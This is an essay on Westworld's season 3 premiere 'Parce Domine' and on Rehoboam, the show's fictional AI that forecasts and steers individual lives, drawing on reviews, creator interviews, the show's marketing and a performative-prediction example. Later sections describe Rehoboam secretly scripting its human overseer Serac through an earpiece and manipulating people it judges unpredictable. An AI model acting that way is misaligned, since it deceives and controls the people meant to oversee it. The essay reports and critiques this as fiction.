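# Westworld's "Parce Domine" and Rehoboam, the AI that scripts human lives

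## What "Parce Domine" shows of a society run by prediction

*Westworld* is an American science fiction series that Lisa Joy and Jonathan Nolan developed for HBO from Michael Crichton's 1973 film of the same name. It ran for four seasons, from 2016 to 2022. The first two take place mostly in a Wild West theme park, one of several owned by the company Delos. Rich visitors there do as they like with the hosts, androids that look and talk like people but are programmed not to hurt guests. The third season moves to the human world. Its first episode, "Parce Domine", broadcast on 15 March 2020, introduces Rehoboam, an AI that forecasts the course of individual lives and, the episode strongly hints, keeps them on it.

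A host lives in a loop, a daily storyline that repeats. *Westworld Season 3 Episode 1 review* (Nair, 2020) describes the loop of Dolores Abernathy, the rancher's daughter at the centre of the series. Every morning she woke, talked briefly with her father and ran errands in town. She met a guest or her suitor Teddy, painted, and rode home at dusk to find her parents dead and an intruder who raped her. Over the first season Dolores became aware of the loop, killed the park's co-creator, Robert Ford, and started an uprising.

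In the second season, Dolores reached the Forge, where Delos kept the data it had secretly recorded about its guests. Kincaid (2021), in *When Was Westworld?*, describes how she then left the island in a copy of Delos executive Charlotte Hale's body, carrying several "pearls", the golf-ball-sized devices that hold hosts' minds. Delos had also been trying to copy human minds. According to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* guide to Rehoboam, those copies failed because the company's models made people too complicated, and simpler mathematics worked better.

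Nolan directed the 68-minute premiere and wrote it with Joy. Collider reported that the live broadcast drew 901,000 viewers, the show's smallest audience to that point and 57% fewer than the 2.1 million who watched the season 2 premiere. HBO's digital platforms brought the total to 1.7 million. The broadcast clashed with a Democratic presidential debate, as SlashFilm's *‘Westworld’ Season 3 Ratings Are Down Down 57% From Season 2* noted, but still drew more viewers than the premieres of HBO's *Watchmen* and *The Outsider*.

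The title is Latin for "Spare, Lord" and comes from a Catholic antiphon, a short sung refrain. Hypable translates the whole verse as "Spare, Lord, spare your people: Be not angry with us forever." Late in the episode, before having a man killed, Dolores tells him that humans had no god, tried to build one and failed. "The real gods are coming," she says, "and they're very angry." The failed god is Rehoboam. Hypable takes the real ones to be the hosts, which would make the title a human plea to the machines that humans used to own.

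Writers disagree about the year in which "Parce Domine" is set. Jaworski's *‘Westworld’ reboots itself out of the park* gives 2058, as do many recaps. The Mary Sue's *Westworld Resumes Functions With a Season 3 Premiere Date* noted that a timeline in an HBO trailer puts a "critical event" on 27 February 2058. But Looper's *Westworld Season 3* cites the park's security footage for an uprising in 2052, and Business Insider's *'Westworld' fans officially figured out when the show is taking place* dates it to 15 June of that year. The premiere takes place about three months after the uprising, so the second half of 2052 fits the series better.

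### Dolores's route to the machine

The episode opens in Beihai, China, at the house of a rich man named Gerald, whom some characters call Jerry. He had ties to both Delos and Incite, the data company that owns Rehoboam, though recaps differ on which company they associate him with. TVLine (2020) reports that he ordered the sale of his stake in Delos after the massacre, and also mentions his old job at Incite, which it misspells as "Insight". The Ringer describes the same two connections and adds that he took confidential files when he left Incite.

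Dolores has taken over the controls of a man's house. She puts glasses on him that make him relive his worst memories, including the death of his first wife, whom he beat, and she takes most of his money and the Incite files. She says she doesn't want to hurt anyone who doesn't try to hurt her, but that he, sadly, will try. "I read your book," she says, meaning his file in the Forge. He comes at her with a golf club, falls, hits his head and dies in the pool. So Dolores makes the episode's first forecast of a person's behaviour, using Delos's data. It comes true within minutes, though she has just robbed and tormented him.

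Some months later, Dolores is living under a dead woman's name and dating Liam Dempsey Jr., the son of Incite's co-founder. He takes her to Los Angeles, shows her Rehoboam, a huge black-and-red sphere, and admits that he can't control it. His father's partner locked him out when his father died, and according to TV Obsessive he can read only the outer layers. Liam calls himself a figurehead. Before he can name the partner, his head of security, Martin Connells, knocks Dolores out with a Taser and, with Liam's consent, arranges to kill her with an overdose. The drugs don't kill her because she is a host. She kills Martin's men, catches Martin and forces him to give her the name Serac. A host copy of Martin then shoots the original and takes his place at Liam's side. Serac doesn't appear in this episode, and later episodes cover his history.

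### Liam's account of Rehoboam

Liam provides most of the premiere's explicit information about Rehoboam. Flying over Los Angeles, he remarks that from above "All you see is the order of it. The plan." When Dolores suggests that Incite controls all of it, even the traffic, Liam plays this down, saying Incite is just a technology company with the best AI. In front of Rehoboam's sphere, he says that nobody can track how many "thoughts", or strategies, it has per second any more.

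Nerdist's *Everything from WESTWORLD’s Season 3 Premiere Explained* quotes Liam Dempsey Jr.'s explanation of Rehoboam's purpose. His father believed that the biggest problem in the world was unrealized potential, and that the world would be better "if you could chart a course for every single person". Dolores replies with a line from Incite's advertising, "A path for everyone." Some viewers had already heard this pitch in a mock commercial from HBO, in which the elder Dempsey promises an algorithm that can deal with anything from climate change to choosing a career.

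This account of the father's intentions comes from his heir, Liam, who has just said that he can't see inside the machine. Liam doesn't make clear whether Rehoboam advises people or compels them, or what data it uses, though phones and browsing histories are a reasonable guess. He is also inconsistent about who made it. He says his father sketched the system in a weekend and spent 15 years building it, but then says that only its "original architect," meaning someone still alive, knows what it is doing now.

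Two other remarks suggest that Rehoboam is even more powerful. Liam tells Dolores that if he were going to give her the name, he would already be dead, since Rehoboam would have known. A woman who represents Serac warns Liam that killing him would be inconvenient, but that "daddy's system" would help them plan for it. Taken at face value, the first remark means the machine can predict a single decision by a single man, and the second means its owner can use it to get away with murder. But neither speaker is neutral, since Liam is frightened and the woman is trying to frighten him. The episode also offers weak evidence against both remarks, because Dolores spends about a month at Liam's side without Serac's people finding her, and they suspect Liam, not her, of tampering with the system.

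### The circles on the screen

At several points, a ring of data with a spike or disturbance in it fills the screen, along with a few words of text. Nerdist counts three of these alerts. The first shows a divergence over China when Dolores breaks into Gerald's house. The second, which The Cinemaholic quotes as "Anomaly Detected: Los Angeles", appears just before the viewer first meets Caleb, the season's human lead. The third reads "elevated scrutiny" and marks London, where Dolores joins Liam at a party. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 1 Review* also praises the circles as a way to move around the globe without title cards.

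At this stage, viewers can only guess whose screen this is. Den of Geek's guide thinks the alerts probably come straight from Rehoboam's processors, while Nerdist takes them for analyses that Serac is reading. Serac's representative gives both ideas some support when she complains to Liam of "turbulence in the data" and says that her side doesn't like surprises. On that reading, a divergence is a point where events departed from what the system predicted. Two of the three alerts follow Dolores, which led Nerdist to conclude that Rehoboam can't predict hosts. The third was more puzzling because it introduces Caleb, a construction worker, asleep in bed. Nerdist wondered whether he was secretly a host, since somebody once shot him in the head and his mother says he isn't her son. Later episodes give a different reason for the alert.

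### Caleb's scores

Caleb Nichols (Aaron Paul) is a former soldier. By day he lays fibre-optic cable at great heights with a robot, George, which does most of the work. His wages don't cover the private facility where his mother lives with dementia, and an employee there suggests moving her to a state-run one. To earn more he needs a better job, and to get one he has to raise his scores.

A phone call shows Caleb's position most clearly. A recruiter tells him he was a strong candidate but didn't get the job, and when he asks how he could improve his chances, he gets no useful answer. The A.V. Club's *Dolores is back, with vengeance, as Westworld returns* quotes the exchange in which he begins to suspect he is talking to a machine. He asks, "Hey, no offense, but are you human?" and the voice replies, "I'm Sean." Elsewhere he says that people call the arrangement a meritocracy in which "the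 system picks the right people for the right job". He supposes that's great, but he doesn't know where it leaves the people who aren't picked.

The episode shows a society that scores its workers and software that turns one of them down without giving a reason, but it doesn't show Rehoboam doing this. Caleb says "the system" and names no company. Den of Geek's guide says he clearly means Incite's, and Liam's talk of charting everyone's course makes that the most likely reading. Other explanations are more mundane. TV Insider's *'Westworld' Returns With a Shiny New Look in Season 3 Premiere (RECAP)* attributes his trouble to automation, which has made jobs scarce, and Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* essay on Caleb supposes that he has a criminal record. Incite's profile of him, which contains its forecast, doesn't appear until the third episode.

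### The voice of Francis

Throughout the episode, Caleb talks on the phone with Francis, an old army friend, who asks about his day and tells him to keep climbing. Viewers gradually learn that Francis died in front of Caleb and that the voice is a computer program. Caleb's therapist, who doesn't have the patience for talk therapy, referred him to it as part of a scheme for veterans.

When he was alive, Francis used to say that the world was a game and that its builders had "rigged it to make sure they always won". When Caleb repeats this, the program answers that you still have to play if you want a chance to win. Caleb knows at once that his friend would never have said that. He tells the program that the real Francis thought the system didn't care whether they lived or died, and he ends the treatment by saying "Unsubscribe."

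The premiere doesn't connect the program to Rehoboam, though a viewer might suspect that Rehoboam uses it to keep a discontented man quiet. Nerdist doubts the program's promise of privacy, and TV Obsessive wonders whether its makers used the same kind of data that Delos took from its guests, but both are speculating. The advice is certainly convenient for whoever runs the game. But in an episode about a machine that supposedly knows what everyone will do, the program fails to predict what a dead man would say about losing, which his friend can do.

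### Crime by app

At night Caleb takes jobs from Rico, an app that hires people to commit crimes. Its name plays on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 American law against organised crime. Rico lists each job's distance and fee, and worse crimes pay more. The Ringer noted categories that include "grand theft auto", "creative accounting" and "redistributive justice". Users have ratings here too, and need a certain level to take bigger jobs. Caleb robs cash machines and makes deliveries, but he refuses "personals", the jobs that target a particular person. His rating therefore stays low, and he fails to advance on Rico as he does in the legal job market.

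The episode's best evidence of constant tracking also comes from Rico. Ash, one of Caleb's partners, carries a device that shuts down nearby cameras and the "loggers" that trace people's movements. The scene shows that these loggers exist, but the claim that their records go to Rehoboam is Nerdist's inference. The premiere doesn't make clear whether Incite tolerates Rico, profits from it or can't stop it.

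The episode uses the app Rico to bring its two stories together. Martin's men use it to order a car and the drugs for Dolores's overdose, under the heading "Party Cleanup", and Caleb takes the job. He sees an unconscious woman in a car and is plainly disturbed. When one of the men points a gun at him, he hands over the drugs and leaves.

### A human loop

The episode presents Caleb's day as a loop. Culturess' *The Westworld season 3 premiere shows us humanity’s loop* (2020) observed that the first shot of him, asleep and alone in half-light, copies the shot that first introduced Dolores. Hypable adds that she used to wake smiling, while he wakes with the sun glaring in his face. The rest of his day roughly parallels hers, with a dead friend's voice in place of her talks with her father and George in place of her errands in town. His mother doesn't know who he is. Ford had already said of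 humans in season 1 that "we live in loops as tight and as closed as the hosts do".

Wealth does not protect people from getting stuck in loops. Dolores asks Gerald, "It's hard to break out of our loops, isn't it?", referring to his violence towards women. At a party, one of Liam's rich friends says that the Delos hosts at least had the dignity to revolt.

Caleb's routine resembles Dolores's loop less than the camerawork suggests. Delos staff wrote her loop and wiped her memory so that she would keep repeating it. Caleb remembers every day of his routine, and the episode shows nobody writing it; bills, a low score and a recruiter called Sean are enough to keep him in it. He can also leave it, at least for a night. After unsubscribing from Francis, he heads back towards where he saw the woman in the car, and Dolores, shot in the abdomen, collapses into his arms. Jaworski suggested that this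 might be the first thing he has decided for himself in ages. Nerdist was less sure, because Dolores had predicted Martin well enough to reach his hiding place before he did and might have predicted Caleb too. Hypable guessed that meeting him was the only part of the evening she hadn't planned.

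## What later episodes and the creators say Rehoboam is

In "Crisis Theory", the last of the season's eight episodes, Dolores tells Caleb that she arranged events so that he would find her. She remembered him from an exercise in a Delos park for training soldiers, where he stood up to a man who wanted to rape the hosts. Earlier episodes explain Rehoboam, the machine she wants to destroy. Dolores describes it to Caleb in episode 3, Serac's memories show its history in episode 5, and Caleb learns in episode 7 what happened to people who didn't fit its plan.

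### From raw data to a life plan

Rehoboam starts from personal records. Dolores tells Caleb that its founders "fed it everyone's raw data" to create a "mirror world" of this one. CBR took this to mean that algorithms play out the most likely course of every life. People generally know that companies record them, and Caleb at first shrugs this off, but the level of detail appals him. Dolores has a transcript from the day his mother, in her first schizophrenic episode, abandoned him in a diner. It even includes the clothes he wore and the food he vomited.

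Rehoboam builds a profile of each person from this material and revises it as events happen. When hired killers come after Caleb in episode 3, the host copy of Martin Connells reports that Incite has lowered Caleb's life expectancy. Den of Geek inferred that the machine follows events in real time and adjusts its probabilities as they unfold.

Rehoboam then uses the profiles to give promising children opportunities and hold others back. Its control extends to family life. Caleb's file, as CBR quotes it, reads "Marriage Not Recommended, Children Not Allowed." The first half is advice and the second is a ban, so Rehoboam does both, a point Liam left open in the premiere.

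Rehoboam can't handle some people, whom the show calls outliers and defines as "agitators you couldn't predict or control," as quoted in Doux Reviews (2020). Serac locks them up and tries to recondition them by altering their memories and behaviour until they fit the plan. He puts those who don't respond into cold storage at a facility in Mexico. According to Kotaku Australia, he also uses war to get rid of outliers, calling it a "wood-chipper" for them.

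Caleb turns out to be one of the few people whose reconditioning worked. The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* describes how he then unknowingly hunted other outliers for Serac's system. He and Francis got these jobs through Rico, the crime app, and took pills that suppressed their memories. One of their captives ran the company that made the pills and had begun to ask too many questions. He warned Caleb that Rico would tell Francis to kill Caleb. Francis admitted it and was about to kill him, but Caleb shot Francis first. The reconditioners replaced the memory with one of Francis dying in a war.

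So the premiere's Los Angeles alert probably did refer to Caleb, as a human outlier and not a secret host. Serac's system used Rico, whoever built it, to set outliers against each other.

### Serac and the earlier machines

Engerraund Serac (Vincent Cassel) first appears in episode 2, at a secluded villa. Smail's *The Mystery Of 'Westworld' Villain Serac* identifies him as the "original architect" Liam had mentioned. Serac wants Maeve, another host from the park, to help him stop Dolores. He had earlier mistaken Maeve for the main threat to his system, which suggests that Rehoboam could detect the trouble hosts were causing but could not identify which host was responsible.

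As boys, Serac and his brother Jean Mi saw a nuclear explosion destroy Paris. CBR dates the explosion to 9 October 2025, more than five years after the season aired. According to Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Review*, the brothers concluded that there was no God and that somebody had to create one to save humanity from extinction. They needed huge amounts of data and got it from Liam Dempsey Sr., who was more interested in making money from the system. Liam's story that his father sketched the machine in a weekend therefore credits Dempsey with the brothers' idea.

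The earlier versions were named Saul, David and Solomon. The Daily Dot dates the start of the Solomon build to 17 April 2039. Solomon was largely Jean Mi's work, and it still exists at the Mexican facility, where Dolores and Caleb go to ask it for a strategy against Serac.

Rehoboam classed Jean Mi himself as an outlier. Serac locked his brother up and justified it to Dempsey by saying that Jean Mi had been planning to kill him. Later Dempsey turned against the project, and Serac killed him and staged a plane crash to hide it. Dempsey had thought he was safe because he had asked Rehoboam whether Serac would harm him. Kotaku Australia reports Serac's explanation that the machine can't foresee certain tiny moments, a "bubble of agency". This limit is important because it applies not only to outliers, who are unpredictable as a class, but also to Serac, who designed the system and whom it had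 cleared.

Serac has a case for interfering in people's lives. In episode 5 he uses Rehoboam's knowledge to stop a South American leader from looting his country and setting off a violent revolution. If the forecasts are right, this saves lives. Doux Reviews objects that nobody has the right to control everyone's fate, and that even the greedy Dempsey understood this in the end. Both positions can be coherent, since Serac's case depends on what Rehoboam achieves, while the objection would hold even if it achieved everything he hoped for.

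### Caleb's forecast

Caleb's profile shows the case against Rehoboam most clearly. In episode 3, Dolores takes him to a pier he often visits and tells him Rehoboam predicts he will kill himself there in 10 to 12 years. Den of Geek lists the obvious grounds for the prediction: he is unmarried, he is a veteran who probably has post-traumatic stress disorder, and he keeps coming back to the pier. CBR adds his mother's mental illness.

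Rehoboam responds to this forecast by treating him as a poor investment, withholding better work, marriage and children instead of getting him help. This explains his job rejection in the premiere, for which "Sean" never gave him the reason. Dolores tells him, "It's about who they'll let you become," and CBR and Den of Geek both describe what she is attacking as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Episode 7 makes the profile look even worse, because it shows that the system did part of the damage that counts against Caleb. He grieves for Francis, but his memory of how Francis died is false. Serac's people put it there after their system had driven the two friends to try to kill each other.

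Viewers can't tell from the season whether Rehoboam's forecast for Caleb was accurate, because he joins Dolores's revolt after she shows it to him and stops living the life it described. They also can't tell how much of his risk came from his past and how much from being refused work, because they never see what would have happened if he had been hired.

### How a wrong score can look right

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose two men each have a 5% chance of a serious breakdown over the next ten years if they have steady work, and a 20% chance if they don't. A program correctly scores the first man at 5% but mistakenly scores the second at 20%. Employers refuse anyone who scores above 10%, so the first man gets a job and the second doesn't, which raises the second man's actual risk to the 20% the program gave him.

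Suppose the same thing happens to 1,000 men with jobs and 1,000 men without. About 50 of the men with jobs have breakdowns, and about 200 of the men without. An auditor who compared the scores with the outcomes would find a perfect match and might recommend the program to other employers. But 150 of those 200 breakdowns happened only because employers believed the score. To discover the mistake, somebody would have to hire some of the high-scoring men anyway and see how they did.

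Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of problem a mathematical form. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of how often each kind of case turns up. In their framework, the distribution depends on the model that people are using. They write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings, and define the model's performative risk as its average error on the data that its own use brings about:

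$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

Here Z is one case, such as a man's record and what happened to him, and ℓ measures how wrong the model was about that case. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data it generates. Its makers can retrain it on new results without changing it.

For the second man, both scores are stable. He works if the program gives him 5% and doesn't if it gives him 20%, so either score turns out to be right. Retraining will therefore never move the program from the harmful score to the harmless one.

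Rewarding the program for accuracy could make things worse. Near-certain events are the easiest to forecast, so the program could lower its average error by wrecking a man's life until his breakdown was 99% certain, instead of letting him work. Serac treats outliers by a similar logic, changing or removing the people Rehoboam can't predict.

### The release of the profiles

In episode 5, Dolores has the host copy of Martin use Liam's private key to get into Rehoboam and then send everyone in the world their own profile. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Recap* lists riots, murders and suicides among the results. Ash, Caleb's partner from the Rico jobs, is so angry at what she reads that she shoots Liam.

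Publishing a forecast lets the person it concerns act on it. Caleb reads that he will kill himself and finds a reason to fight, but someone else might read the same prediction and give up. Dolores means to free people, but she gives them Rehoboam's most frightening predictions about their lives all at once, with nobody to explain them.

In the finale, Serac warns that Solomon's strategy will end humanity within decades and shows Rehoboam's forecast as proof. Maeve then discovers that Rehoboam is feeding him his lines, including the warning about what will happen without Rehoboam, through a hidden earpiece. Serac has become a figurehead for Rehoboam, as Liam was for Serac.

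Maeve turns on Serac, and control of the system passes to Caleb. Accounts differ on what he does with it. Den of Geek's recap says he deletes Rehoboam, and Gizmodo Australia says he gives the "final command to destroy the system." TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ EPs on Dolores’ Finale Fate, Hale’s New Plan* says he and Maeve shut it down, which might mean it could be restarted. Deletion is the better description because Caleb orders Rehoboam on screen to erase itself, and it appears to obey.

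Rehoboam's destruction doesn't prove Serac wrong. Bernard, another host from the park, concludes that Rehoboam was delaying society's collapse and could never have prevented it. The season ends with cities rioting, before viewers can tell whether Rehoboam's last forecast was accurate.

### What Nolan and Joy said they meant

At San Diego Comic-Con in 2019, Nolan said one of the season's big themes would be "algorithmic determinism", according to The Playlist's *Jonathan Nolan Explains How ‘Blade Runner’ Influenced ‘Westworld’ Season 3*. His example was Netflix, which tracks what people watch and tells them what to watch next. "Just picture that applied to every part of your whole life," he said. He added that technologists discuss the idea in hushed tones because they know they have already built it.

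Nolan gave a fuller account in Entertainment Weekly's *Westworld showrunner*. The interviewer suggested that the earlier seasons were about people caught in their own loops, while this one was about technology that predicts and shapes behaviour. Nolan agreed completely and called it "a feedback loop between the two." He said the four broadcast networks of his childhood sometimes showed him things he would never have chosen, whereas recommendation feeds offer more of whatever first caught a person's interest. In politics, he said, people end up hearing only what they already believe.

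He was harsher about Facebook, which he said had always been "slightly terrifying" to anyone paying attention. Without naming the company, he also complained that the world's leading source of news had given up editorial responsibility and left the hard decisions to an algorithm.

Nolan said people aren't more afraid of these systems because "they really don't work." Nobody watches only what a platform recommends or buys only what it advertises. He expected the question of free will to become more pressing as the technology improved. Rehoboam is his picture of a recommendation system that does work. Caleb can't ignore an employer's refusal to hire him the way a viewer can ignore a suggested film.

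The creators also presented the setting as an extension of the present. In an HBO feature that Den of Geek quotes, Joy pointed to the digital trail that phone calls, emails and location tracking leave. Nolan asked what the world would look like after 30 more years on the same course. He repeated the question in SYFY WIRE's *Westworld's Jonathan Nolan on building the present-based future of S3*, where the trends included a widening gap between rich and poor. He also said real dystopias don't look like dystopias, which helps explain why his Los Angeles is so clean and handsome.

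Statements like these are good evidence of what worried Nolan while he made the season, but weaker evidence of what the season means, because he was promoting it and was one of several writers. Denise Thé, for instance, wrote the episode in which Caleb learns his forecast. Nolan's descriptions also changed. In WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* (2018), he called the show "a flight of fancy, and a parable, more than anything else." A year later he told the Comic-Con audience that for the third season "we discard the idea of metaphor." The first remark answered a question about whether AI would develop as it does in the series, so the two don't quite contradict each other, but they could support different interpretations.

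The episodes support some of Nolan's claims better than others. Caleb's profile is exactly the feedback loop he described. The straight line from the present is harder to find in a story that includes the nuclear destruction of Paris and a secret store of frozen dissidents.

Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which Nolan said he was afraid of "humans misusing or being misled by these technologies," not of Evan Rachel Wood, who plays Dolores, as a robot. That concern fits Serac, who both misuses Rehoboam and is misled by it.

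### A king in the lobby

Rehoboam appears to be named after the biblical king, the son of Solomon and grandson of David. His harsh rule drove the northern tribes of Israel to revolt and left him with only the smaller kingdom of Judah. Den of Geek suggested this source early in the season, and episode 5 seemed to confirm it by naming the earlier builds Saul, David and Solomon.

When a reporter from Insider asked Nolan about Rehoboam's name, he said he was ashamed to admit, after nine years in Catholic school, that it had "nothing to do with the biblical reference" (Selcke, 2020). He said it was a homage to *Stand on Zanzibar*, John Brunner's 1968 novel about an overcrowded future, in which the General Technics corporation owns an AI called Shalmaneser.

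Brunner's computer stands in the company's lobby, and Nolan loved that idea. He said companies like Google and Facebook keep their hardware out of sight, partly because it needs so much power. Rehoboam is a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles, and he imagined that such machines would let a company put its hardware on display. Schoolchildren could walk around it and conclude there was nothing to fear, while only a handful of people understood what it was doing. In the premiere, Liam similarly shows Dolores the whole sphere while telling her almost nothing about it.

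Selcke accepted the debt to Brunner but still thought the name was biblical. Shalmaneser was an Assyrian king, and Selcke guessed that the series had picked up Brunner's habit of naming computers after ancient rulers. That seems right, since the novel explains why the machine has a king's name and stands in a lobby, but not why its predecessors are Saul, David and Solomon, in the correct order. Nolan can be telling the truth about where the idea began even though somebody also put a biblical pattern in the series. The pattern fits the plot, in which an heir to Solomon provokes a revolt. Asked whether the novel hinted at the season's ending, Nolan said that things turn out badly for most people in it but "OK for Shalmaneser," which fares better than Rehoboam does.

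### Incite comes to Las Vegas

HBO introduced Incite to the public months before the premiere. Gizmodo's *The Newest Teaser for Westworld’s Next Season Is an Ad* reports that the mock commercial with the elder Dempsey first appeared at a real WIRED magazine panel, supposedly sponsored by Incite, on the promise and peril of data. The company also had a website with the slogan "If Data is Destiny, Then You Chart the Path." According to Promax, visitors who clicked "Privacy Act" found the season's official trailer. If they watched it enough times, other trailers replaced it, including "Free Will is Not Free".

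The Privacy Act is a fictional law from 2039, the same year as the Solomon build. Winter Is Coming's *Westworld viral marketing catches us up on our dystopian future* (2020) reproduces a mock email stating that legislators had "partnered with Incite" on the new rules to give consumers back control of their data. That claim seems darker after episode 3, when viewers learn where everyone's data went.

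In January 2020, HBO held an Incite dinner for journalists and online personalities in Las Vegas during CES, the consumer technology show. GamesBeat's *The DeanBeat* (2020) and Input (2020) give first-hand accounts. The invitation form asked for guests' social media accounts, and guests signed a "Waiver Forever". During the dinner, actors casually mentioned guests' travels, relationships and new jobs. Each guest had a personal menu, and a hostess asked whether it was "surprising how nice it was to give up that little freedom."

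The writers who attended found the dinner creepy, but it didn't involve an AI like Rehoboam. The actors had memorised more than 600 pages of script, and Input's writer traced the details about himself to things he had posted publicly. The staff still had to ask who wanted red wine and who wanted white. GamesBeat's writer had no place card when he arrived, and he believed they had confused him with another guest with the same surname. The dinner showed how much information strangers can collect about a person, but not that they can use it to predict what the person will do next.

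Steven Cardwell, HBO's vice president of program marketing, told GamesBeat that Incite was presenting a "strategy engine" that removed the need for choice. He also said HBO was there only to start a conversation, not to provide "any answers or point of view". While promoting the same season, Nolan told Entertainment Weekly that "we're clearly on a very dangerous path."

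## How critics and scholars read the story

Reviewers of "Parce Domine" in March 2020 had to judge Rehoboam from Liam's hints, a few on-screen alerts and Caleb's bad luck. On the review site Rotten Tomatoes, 81% of 26 reviews were favourable, with an average score of 7.25 out of 10. Reviewers disagreed about the new setting, which some saw as a comment on data and class and others found much like the future cities in other science fiction.

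### The premiere in March 2020

The A.V. Club's reviewer described a society in which "everyone works according to the dictations of an algorithm" and thought Caleb made the series' interest in class more explicit. The reviewer particularly liked Rico because it means even crime no longer offers the poor a quick way up. The reviewer also enjoyed hearing "Common People", Pulp's song about a rich student who wants to live like the poor, during one of Dolores's fights. But the reviewer thought the city looked like "a car commercial brought to life" and that this might show the creators' limited imagination.

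Den of Geek named Rehoboam as the reason society runs so smoothly and Caleb can't rise above his station. Its reviewer, who had worked in human resources, thought the call from "Sean" was the ultimate in impersonal treatment. Hotchka described a future of "believable control and class disparity".

Gizmodo Australia called the episode the least exciting of the show's season premieres. Its reviewer had seen all-controlling AIs many times before and found the dystopia "not-particularly-distinct". The review also stated as fact that Rehoboam assigns Caleb his construction work, which the premiere only hints at. Another reviewer with a different opinion of the episode made the same inference, so the hint was evidently strong, and episode 3 largely confirmed it.

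Sean T. Collins, who reviewed the season for Rolling Stone, was more enthusiastic. In *“Westworld” thoughts, Season Three, Episode One*, he called the premiere "part Black Mirror, part Battlestar Galactica" and a major improvement. *Black Mirror* is an anthology about technology that goes wrong, and *Battlestar Galactica* is about machines that turn on the people who built them, so the description suits an episode that divides its time between Caleb and Dolores.

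Berman (2020) reviewed the season for Time in *Westworld Season 3 Is Hard Reset That Feels Like a Long Con*, after seeing half of it, including the episode in which Caleb learns his forecast. She wrote that Dolores and Caleb share a disdain for rich technocrats who can "circumscribe individual lives through proprietary data", but she thought the show buried its ideas under confusion about who was a host and what was a simulation. That complaint applies less to the premiere, which The A.V. Club found surprisingly straightforward.

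### Big data as a villain

Critics liked Season 3 less as it went on. It has a 73% rating on Rotten Tomatoes from 222 reviews, and an audience score of 61%. Episodes 5, 7 and 8, which explain the most about Rehoboam, had the lowest approval ratings of the series up to then. After the finale, The A.V. Club called the show "not especially thoughtful or unique".

David Sims of The Atlantic, quoted in Primetimer's *Westworld hasn't been able to fix its villain problem*, argued that each season finds a new villain in society: human nature in season 1, the company that spied on its guests in season 2, and big data in season 3. He considered big data a "worthy and timely subject" but not "a compelling onscreen villain".

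The writers seem to have anticipated the problem, because they made Serac the machine's human representative. Few critics thought this helped. Complex called him a "human copout", so villainous that he let the show avoid the morally grey story it had promised about Dolores. Faucheux, in *Review of Westworld, Seasons 2-3* (2021), written for the Science Fiction Research Association, defended the season as a whole but found Serac's plot "cartoonish at best". She pointed out that the show never explains who destroyed Paris, even though the city's destruction is supposed to justify everything he does.

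Sims is right that a database can't sustain a fight scene. But the call from "Sean" is one of the premiere's most effective scenes, and it has no villain. Caleb can't argue with the caller or find out who made the decision. Data works well as an obstacle there, but it becomes a problem when the season needs somebody for Dolores to defeat.

### The gaps in an AI-run world

The critic Abigail Nussbaum made the most detailed case against the season in *Deus Ex* (2020). She called its AI-run society "a brilliant expansion of the show's central conceit" but argued that the writers didn't think the idea through. In her account, the series had always treated hosts and humans as effectively the same, except that capitalism marks the hosts as disposable. In this season, Dolores discovers that most humans also live in loops that somebody else designed.

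Her first example comes from the premiere. Rehoboam supposedly monitors everyone, yet Dolores and Martin's men fight a long gun battle and car chase across a major city without attracting the police. A defender could reply that Rehoboam has no data on hosts and so couldn't have predicted Dolores's actions, and Serac's early mistake about Maeve gives this some support. But Rehoboam would need only camera footage to detect a gunfight, and Martin and his men are humans whom Incite should know very well.

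A better reply is that Incite's own head of security planned the killing and had good reason to keep the police away. Faucheux observes that people in this world can hire the police as mercenaries, and that murders seem to have no consequences. This would explain why no police are at the scene, though viewers have to infer the arrangement themselves.

Nussbaum also found a contradiction in the story of Charlotte Hale, the Delos executive whom a copy of Dolores impersonates. In a flashback, the real Charlotte is under fire during the hosts' uprising and makes an injured host record a message to her young son. Later, Serac exposes the impostor because she turns to her family in a crisis, which, according to Rehoboam, the real Charlotte would "never" have done. Nussbaum asks whether this is a plot hole or a sign that Rehoboam's analysis is worthless, and complains that the show's writers don't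 care enough to tell us.

It could also be a genuine mistake. Charlotte recorded the message on Delos's island, and Serac spends the season trying to get Delos's data, so Rehoboam may never have had access to it. In that case, Rehoboam was wrong about Charlotte but still identified the impostor. Serac would have no reason to look for the mistake, because the conclusion was correct.

Nussbaum also discusses a doctor in the mental hospital that holds William, a violent park guest from the earlier seasons. The doctor's profile gives her a high chance of abusing prescription drugs and sleeping with patients, and Nussbaum wonders how such a person got into medical school. Rehoboam updates its profiles, so the risk might have appeared after she qualified. Even so, it is strange that the system bars Caleb from better work because he may harm himself, yet lets a doctor who may harm others keep her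 job.

Nussbaum took her title from a 2000 computer game whose ending she thought the finale had copied. Caleb must choose between safety under Rehoboam and a freedom that may destroy humanity, and she found both options weightless because the season had done so little to make its world convincing. The choice is less simple than she suggests if Bernard is right that Rehoboam was only delaying the collapse, but Caleb doesn't know this when he decides, so it adds no drama to the scene.

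### Free will, again

The science fiction novelist Peter Watts liked many of the same ideas and was just as disappointed. In *Rape and Beans* (2020), he described season 3 as Westworld turned inside out, with a whole planet on which "the AIs run the Humans". He thought the story across three seasons was coherent in theory. The hosts break out of a small artificial world, the company fails to contain them, and the large world outside turns out to be artificial too. Watts had worked on a video game about AI-run societies that put malcontents into cold storage, and had feared that players would accuse it of copying *Westworld*.

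Watts defended the city that other reviewers found generic. He noticed high-tech levees holding back risen seas, plants growing from the roofs of skyscrapers, and light traffic at all hours, and inferred an optimistic history in which people had coped with climate change. This could also explain the empty streets that had puzzled Nussbaum. He was more critical of the riots, in which a huge robot fires one gas canister and leaves the rest to policemen with plastic shields.

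Watts mainly complained that the series had already made its point about free will in 2016, yet robots were still telling anguished humans that their choices were an illusion. He advised the writers to get out of their own loop. He has a point, since Ford compared human lives to the hosts' loops in season 1.

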